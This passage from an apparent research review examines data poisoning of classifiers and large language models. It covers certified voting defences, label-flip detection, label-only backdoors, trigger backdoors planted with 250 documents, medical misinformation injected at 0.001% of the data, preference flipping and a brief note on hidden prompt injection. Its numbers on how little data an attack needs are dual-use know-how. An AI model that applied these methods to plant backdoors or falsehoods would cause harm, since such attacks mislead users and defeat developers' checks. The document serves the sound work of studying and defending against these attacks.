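where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. A lesion with 80 "benign" votes would be safe against only 29 flips, because a tie would change its result.

The attacker in the running example can flip 200 labels, but even a unanimous vote among 100 models withstands only about 50 flips. To protect even one prediction against 200 flips, the hospital would need at least 400 models, each trained on about 25 images. Such models may be so inaccurate that they rarely agree.

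Levine and Feizi reduced this problem by having all the models share features that a network had learned from the whole image collection without labels. With 1,000 models, they reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At least half of the test images were classified correctly and would still be if an attacker flipped 392 labels, or 0.8% of the total.

The guarantee is much weaker if the attacker can also add or remove images, because the models can't safely share what they learn from images that may be poisoned. With 50 models, accuracy fell to 70.2%, and half of the test images were safe against only nine additions or removals. Altering an existing image counts as one removal and one addition.

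*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger works only because of poisoned training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to data with linked examples by putting each suspect link or label in exactly one part.

The formula assumes that a single false label gives the attacker full control of a model, which is usually too pessimistic. If every model in the hospital's example changed its vote only at the third flip, the attacker would need 93 flips to change the result instead of 31. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flips each model can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the ensemble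 was guaranteed to withstand a median of 219 flips with 10 models but only 173 with 1,000, so dividing the data more finely weakened the guarantee. However, the paper's main results are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for very wide ones.

### Protecting one patient or the average

These guarantees apply to one prediction at a time, so they are a natural defence against targeted manipulation. An attacker who wants general degradation has to use the same poisoned data against every patient.

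Suppose five models vote on melanomas from three patients. Models 1, 2 and 3 get the first one right, models 3, 4 and 5 the second, and models 1, 2 and 4 the third. An attacker who can choose one model to control can change the result for any one of the patients, so no individual prediction is safe. But no model is right about all three, so the attacker can cause at most two errors.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, developed a way to calculate this collective guarantee for voting systems. The guarantee is never weaker than a count of the predictions that are individually safe, and it is often much stronger. Calculating it exactly takes too long for a large test set, so they split the set into small groups and add up the worst case for each. The result is still valid but more cautious.

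Chen and colleagues consider attacks on the whole test set more important and more harmful, because poisoned data affect every prediction a model makes. That view is reasonable for a hospital estimating how many patients might suffer, but only the individual guarantee matters to a patient with a personal enemy.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) handles both goals with the same calculation, without a vote. The method expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and proves that no other attack does more damage. To switch from degradation to targeted manipulation or a backdoor, a developer would mainly need to change the quantity that the attacker maximises, although the published experiments cover only degradation.

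So far this works only for tiny models. With a linear classifier, 100 training examples and a one-hour time limit, Sosnin and colleagues could prove they had found the worst attack only for five flips or fewer. For more flips, they still got a valid upper bound on the damage, but not necessarily the tightest one. Each guarantee also covers only one starting point for training and one order of the data.

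### Finding dishonest participants in federated learning

In federated learning, nobody can check the labels centrally, because each participant, such as a hospital, keeps its own data. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) instead asks each participant to report how often the shared model agrees with its labels. A participant that has flipped its labels should report low agreement.

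An honest cancer centre might report low agreement too, because more of its cases are difficult. Suppose the shared model gets 90% of moles and 60% of melanomas right. A general clinic where 90% of the lesions are moles should report 87%, and a cancer centre where 80% are melanomas should report 66%. AntiFLipper compares each report with the figure expected for that participant's mix of cases, so 66% from the centre would be normal, but 70% from the clinic would be suspicious. A further check compares each participant's changes to the model's last layer with those of the others.

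In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 8 of 20 participants swapped all their labels in pairs. Accuracy was 44.2% without a defence and 72.0% with AntiFLipper, which excluded all eight attackers and no honest participants. The adjustment for the mix of cases mattered most when participants' data differed greatly. With no attackers, a version that used unadjusted reports excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest participants, and accuracy fell to 16.3%.

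Attackers can also lie in their reports. AntiFLipper still caught all of them when the participants' data differed moderately, but only 1 of 24 over three runs when the data differed severely. If attackers hold most of the examples of a class, their reports largely determine what the server expects for that class.

When the attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper again found all of the attackers, but accuracy was slightly lower than without any defence (72.1% compared with 73.6%). Excluding the attackers also removed the three quarters of their labels that were correct. A hospital network might still want to know who the attackers were.

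### Auditing labels for a hidden backdoor

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an existing attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. With 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, a network classified 99.7% of truck pictures containing the trigger as deer. The trigger was a faint wave pattern that didn't appear in the training pictures.

The backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.6% to 89.5%. That is a damage ratio of about 1, higher than most random label flipping produced in the earlier experiments. A developer with a test set of 10,000 pictures could easily detect a three-point fall, but only if they knew what accuracy to expect from clean labels.

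Many defences look for false labels by examining how a model trained on those labels represents the images. Dey and Islam suspected that this was a mistake, because training had adapted the representation to fit the false labels. They applied the same neighbour check to different representations and measured how often it rated a false label more suspicious than a true one. When they flipped labels to make the network confuse dogs with cats, the check succeeded 54.6% of the time with the poisoned model's own representation, hardly better than guessing. It succeeded 96.7% of the time with DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels.

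Their most effective audit compared each image with the average of every class in DINOv2's representation and deleted images that fitted another class much better than their own. In the truck attack, it deleted 6% of the training set. After retraining, the backdoor worked 0.2% of the time and accuracy recovered to 92.2%. SPECTRE, a defence that examines the poisoned model, reduced the attack's success to 1.0% but deleted 20% of the images. In the dog attack, the backdoor still worked 24.3% of the time after the DINOv2 audit.

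A false label is hardest to detect where an honest annotator might have made the same mistake. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted the pictures an attacker could relabel without most of their nearest neighbours having a label different from the new one. They found none for trucks relabelled as deer and 265 for dogs relabelled as cats.

They also tried Confident Learning, a standard method for finding labelling errors. In the dog attack, it was slightly better than their audit at rating false labels as more suspicious than true ones. But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit. A tool can therefore be good at finding labelling errors in general and still miss enough of the important ones for a backdoor to work.

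An attacker who knows about the audit can evade it. When the attacker chose dog labels that would pass the audit as normal, the audit found only 1.4% of the flips, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5%. The experiments used only CIFAR-10, whose pictures resemble those that DINOv2 learned from. Dey and Islam warn that DINOv2's representation may not group medical scans usefully.

### When degradation is the louder goal

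General degradation is easier to notice when the attacker needs to do a lot of damage and the developer has trustworthy test labels. For example, a saboteur who wants a spam filter switched off has to make it visibly bad. An attacker who wants one loan approved needs only a single wrong answer, which average accuracy will not reveal.

A targeted attack can be easier to notice than indiscriminate degradation when the saboteur is patient or the target is a whole group. In the skin-lesion example, 200 flips spread at random would probably lower accuracy by less than one point, while the same number concentrated on pale melanomas lowers it by two. With 1,000 test cases for each model, a comparison with an earlier clean model would detect the targeted attack about 30% of the time and the random flips at most about 11% of the time.

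If the hospital also tested its model on pale melanomas separately, a drop from 24 to 4 correct out of 30 would be obvious, as long as the test labels were correct. The random flips would probably still go unnoticed, because they don't affect any one type of lesion enough to stand out.

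## Whether large language models change the comparison

Experiments since 2024 show that a small amount of poisoned training data can teach a large language model a hidden response or a false claim without changing its scores on standard tests. There is much less evidence about how much poisoned data it would take to make a model worse at everything.

### What takes the place of labels

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns from web pages and other text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The next token serves as the label, so whoever writes a web page supplies both the inputs and the labels. A page that gives Berlin as the capital of France acts as a flipped label.

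In fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with answers they want it to imitate. An attacker at this stage can pair a prompt with a bad answer.

Developers then often train the model on human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. That choice is the label, so flipping it swaps the preferred and rejected answers without changing either text. This is the closest equivalent to changing a label from "malignant" to "benign".

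### 250 documents and a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

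With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. At the standard amount of training, the largest model processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the about 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the about 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

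The hypothetical lender example suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the training data. To reverse the prediction for a group with 200 honest records, the attacker had to flip 101 of them. A trigger that never appears in clean text creates a new group with no honest records, so adding clean text gives the model no evidence against the poison. An attacker who wants the model to write badly on every subject lacks this advantage, because all the clean text trains the model to write well.

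Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack, but the model produces gibberish only when someone supplies the trigger. By the definitions used here, the attack is a backdoor with gibberish as its chosen output. The damage ratio on ordinary prompts would be about zero, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a chatbot unreliable in general.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, and the poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison.

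### Poison that survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested this on models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless, and trained it on preferences.

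A gibberish backdoor survived all of this when the poison made up just 0.001% of the pretraining data, or about a million tokens. At 0.1%, some models produced gibberish for every prompt with the trigger, but no more than clean models did for prompts without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners could put such a trigger on their pages to keep a chatbot that retrieves a page from writing anything sensible about it.

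They also tried to change a model's answers to comparison questions without using a trigger. They wrote invented chats in which the assistant always favoured one product over another or got a factual comparison wrong, for example by saying that California is larger than Texas. After all the later training, the poisoned models were more likely than clean ones to favour the attacker's answer, even when the questions were worded differently.

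The attack meant to plant false beliefs used 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with less. It's therefore unclear whether planting false beliefs takes a hundred times as much poisoned data as planting a backdoor.

Some attacks survived safety training, but a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests had no consistent effect afterwards. The models had seen only about 5% of the text that a full training run on the same collection would use, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the models may have been too weak to learn this more complicated behaviour.

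### Medical falsehoods at 0.001% of the data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with medical articles that an AI model had written to contain harmful errors.

The researchers first trained six 1.3-billion-parameter models on data in which false articles about general medicine, neurosurgery or medications made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. They then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that would do measurable harm. In a 4-billion-parameter model, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation was enough. According to a passage from the study that Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, this took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and "led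 to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

That figure is probably in percentage points. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of this model's answers contained incorrect information. A relative increase of 4.8% would be only about a third of a point, which would be very hard to distinguish from chance in a manual review of hundreds of passages. A rise of 4.8 points would mean that harmful answers went from just over 2% to just over 7%. More than nine in ten answers were still harmless, although the whole model "becomes compromised" according to Tangermann's headline.

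TechSpot quotes an estimate that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at the same rate would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100. That cost covers only writing the articles, and the attacker would still have to get them into the training data.

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, which include multiple-choice questions from licensing and entrance exams that cover all of medicine. As with the rare classes discussed earlier, errors on one small topic such as vaccines can hardly change the overall score. Models this small also tend to do poorly on medical exams, so they may have had little accuracy to lose.

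The study's supplementary material describes three common remedies: telling the model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output, although instructions and abstracts might work better with models that have learned to follow instructions.

### The proposed check on medical answers

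The researchers proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. A program breaks each answer into simple claims, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache", and looks for them in a database of 416,302 medical relationships. It allows for synonyms and negations, and flags any answer containing a claim it can't match.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The supplement also gives its overall accuracy as 78.1%. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, which makes the results less impressive, and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

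Suppose instead that 7% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. Out of 1,000 answers, the check would catch about 64 of the 70 harmful ones but also flag more than 500 of the 930 harmless ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right. A hospital could still use the check to decide which answers a doctor should read first, but it couldn't simply block every answer flagged.

### Which goal the medical attack serves

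The vaccine attack resembles a subpopulation attack because it targets a topic without using a trigger. Like other targeted manipulation, it harms only answers about that topic and leaves test scores unchanged. It would achieve the aim of someone who wants to turn people against vaccines.

But the attacker can only make more of the model's output wrong, not choose exactly what it writes. TechSpot reports that with 0.5% or 1% of the data poisoned, the models also wrote more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't covered. That would also satisfy a saboteur who wanted a medical chatbot to be unsafe in general. The attack fits the view that the two goals are ends of a range better than it fits either goal alone.

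### A false fact can cause other errors

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, asked what happens when a model has to use a false fact. They further trained eight language models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. For comparison, they trained the same models on matching true statements.

The models were then asked about the capital directly, and they also played a game with eight city cards, one naming the true capital and another the false one. A fixed rule sets seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four particular cities, and picks the card that best fits the model's answers. One wrong answer can't change the result. The table shows five of the models.

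| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Rise in false capitals picked in the game | Fall in game accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 14.4 points | 22.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.7 points | 7.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 10.3 points | 26.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B-Instruct | 95.8% | 3.8 points | 5.3 points |

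The attack nearly always changed the model's direct answer but rarely made it choose the false capital in the game, so it gave an attacker little control over the model's decisions. However, accuracy fell by more than the rise in false capitals, because mixing answers based on the true and false facts can lead the model to a third city that the attacker did not choose.

The poisoning hardly reduced general knowledge. One poisoned model scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU, a benchmark with questions on 57 subjects, than it had before the extra training. But the version trained on true statements lost almost as much, so the falsehoods accounted for only 0.31 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

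Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, so an audit that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

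Correcting a falsehood may not repair the damage. In one experiment, further training on true statements restored the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the formerly poisoned models got only 10.8% of the games right, compared with 12.5% for picking cards at random. Models that had never learned the falsehoods got 88.4% right after the same extra training. The experiment used only one type of model and three runs. Most of the ability came back when the original poison had added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them.

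### Flipped preferences

Random preference flips should mostly cancel out, as random label flips do in classifiers, but flips concentrated on one topic don't. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attacker who finds the comparisons about a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. Developers often use such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during further training. The reward model then gives the wrong scores on that topic.

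An attacker can also aim for one particular finished model. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analysed attackers who add invented comparisons, and left flipping existing ones as an open question. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studied flipping for direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on the comparisons without a reward model.

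In the simplified type of model they studied, each flip pushes the parameters in a fixed direction, whatever the parameters currently are. As with the earlier threshold for faulty classifiers, the flips have to cancel the clean data's pull away from the model the attacker wants. If $g$ is the total pull and $\beta$ is a training setting, the number of flips $k$ must satisfy

$$k\ge\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

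Suppose 10,000 comparisons have a total pull of 200, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The attacker then has to flip at least 1,000 labels, or 10%. Doubling the number of comparisons of the same kind doubles both the pull and the minimum number of flips. The attacker therefore needs a fixed share of the data here, whereas the attacks by Souly and colleagues needed a fixed number of documents.

A trigger doesn't always remove this difficulty. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr poisoned preference data to try to plant a backdoor that would make a model comply with any harmful request. According to a later study of backdoors, they failed when they poisoned less than about 5% of the data.

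The simulated attack on user feedback described earlier needed only a few hundred interactions, but that attacker could also get the model to write the false answers. Someone who only flips existing labels can't do that. There seems to be no established ratio of damage to flipped preferences, as there is to flipped labels for classifiers, so it is unclear how many preferences an attacker would have to flip to make a chatbot worse in general.

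In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proposed a defence that calculates how much flipping each comparison's label could change the model, then discards the comparisons with the largest possible effect. It doesn't try to identify which labels were flipped. The discarded comparisons are the ones whose two answers differ most in the features the model uses, so the defence also removes some of the most informative honest data. This makes the model less faithful to people's preferences, with no benefit if nobody has attacked.

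### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data, which developers might expect to dilute poison, can make it more effective. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

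The same thing happened with wrong labels. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and fine-tuned a small classifier on these and correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the fine-tuning data.

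They suggest that the clean examples tell the model what to blame. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists for other users rule out the task and leave the name. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, their simple statistical model puts the strength of the backdoor at

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

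where $q$ is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task and 0 if they are unrelated, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration ($a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 3% with no clean data, 37% with 1,000 matching examples and 76% with 100,000. With unrelated data it stays at 3%.

In the experiments, too, unrelated data mostly failed to produce the effect. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and poison of their own design. Even so, the result is a problem for developers who test each new batch of data separately, because a batch that seems harmless alone may plant a backdoor when combined with the rest. It also makes the poisoning budget a poor measure of danger for this kind of attack, since adding clean data lowers the poisoned share while making the attack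 stronger.

### What filtering and later training can stop

Developers of language models have several ways to limit poison, and most of them work better against broad degradation than against a narrow falsehood.

Filters that look for unnatural text can catch gibberish. Zhang and colleagues expect them to miss false comparisons in fluent English, which have none of the usual signs of bad data. Deduplication removes repeated documents, but an attacker can easily generate thousands of different articles that make the same false claim. Poison Fountain's pages also all differ from one another.

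Curated sources protect common subjects better than rare ones. The supplement to the medical study counts how often The Pile mentions each medical term. Most mentions come from PubMed, a collection of biomedical research that outsiders can't freely edit, but a significant share comes from the open web. Depression and stroke are among the most frequent subjects, and names of particular drugs are among the rarest. An attacker who plants a false claim about an obscure drug has little correct text to compete with, whereas one who wants the model to be wrong about everything has to compete with all the correct text in the training data.

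Later training has had mixed results in removing the effects of poisoning. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But the 2024 gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and preference training. Tian and Rizoiu found that further training on text that didn't mention the countries in question left the false capitals in place, and in one study the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct facts did suppress the false capitals, but a developer can do that only after discovering which facts are wrong.

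A model that had become much worse at everything would be easier to discover, because developers compare each new model with earlier ones on many benchmarks before releasing it.

### What is known about the largest models

The 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was the largest in any published pretraining experiment of this kind when the study appeared in October 2025. The leading commercial models learn from far more text. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would make up about 0.000003% of the data, and nobody has published a test of whether that would still be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the long fine-tuning and safety training that companies use.

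Results from smaller models do not clearly predict how large ones will respond to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison into revealing their private instructions, but saw no clear effect of size on the other attacks. In the capitals game, the false fact influenced fewer decisions as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model did much worse than several smaller ones.

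Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data at several poisoning rates and check which ones remain in the finished model. This would show how much poisoned data a backdoor needs at full scale, without waiting for an attack. Developers could not measure how much it takes to degrade a model in general this way without spoiling an expensive training run.

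Chatbots that search the web or act for their users may be easier to attack by means other than their training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that instructions hidden in a web page or a clinical note are often a more pressing risk for such systems than poisoned training data. An attacker can use these instructions to target a particular answer without adding anything to the training data or waiting for the next model.
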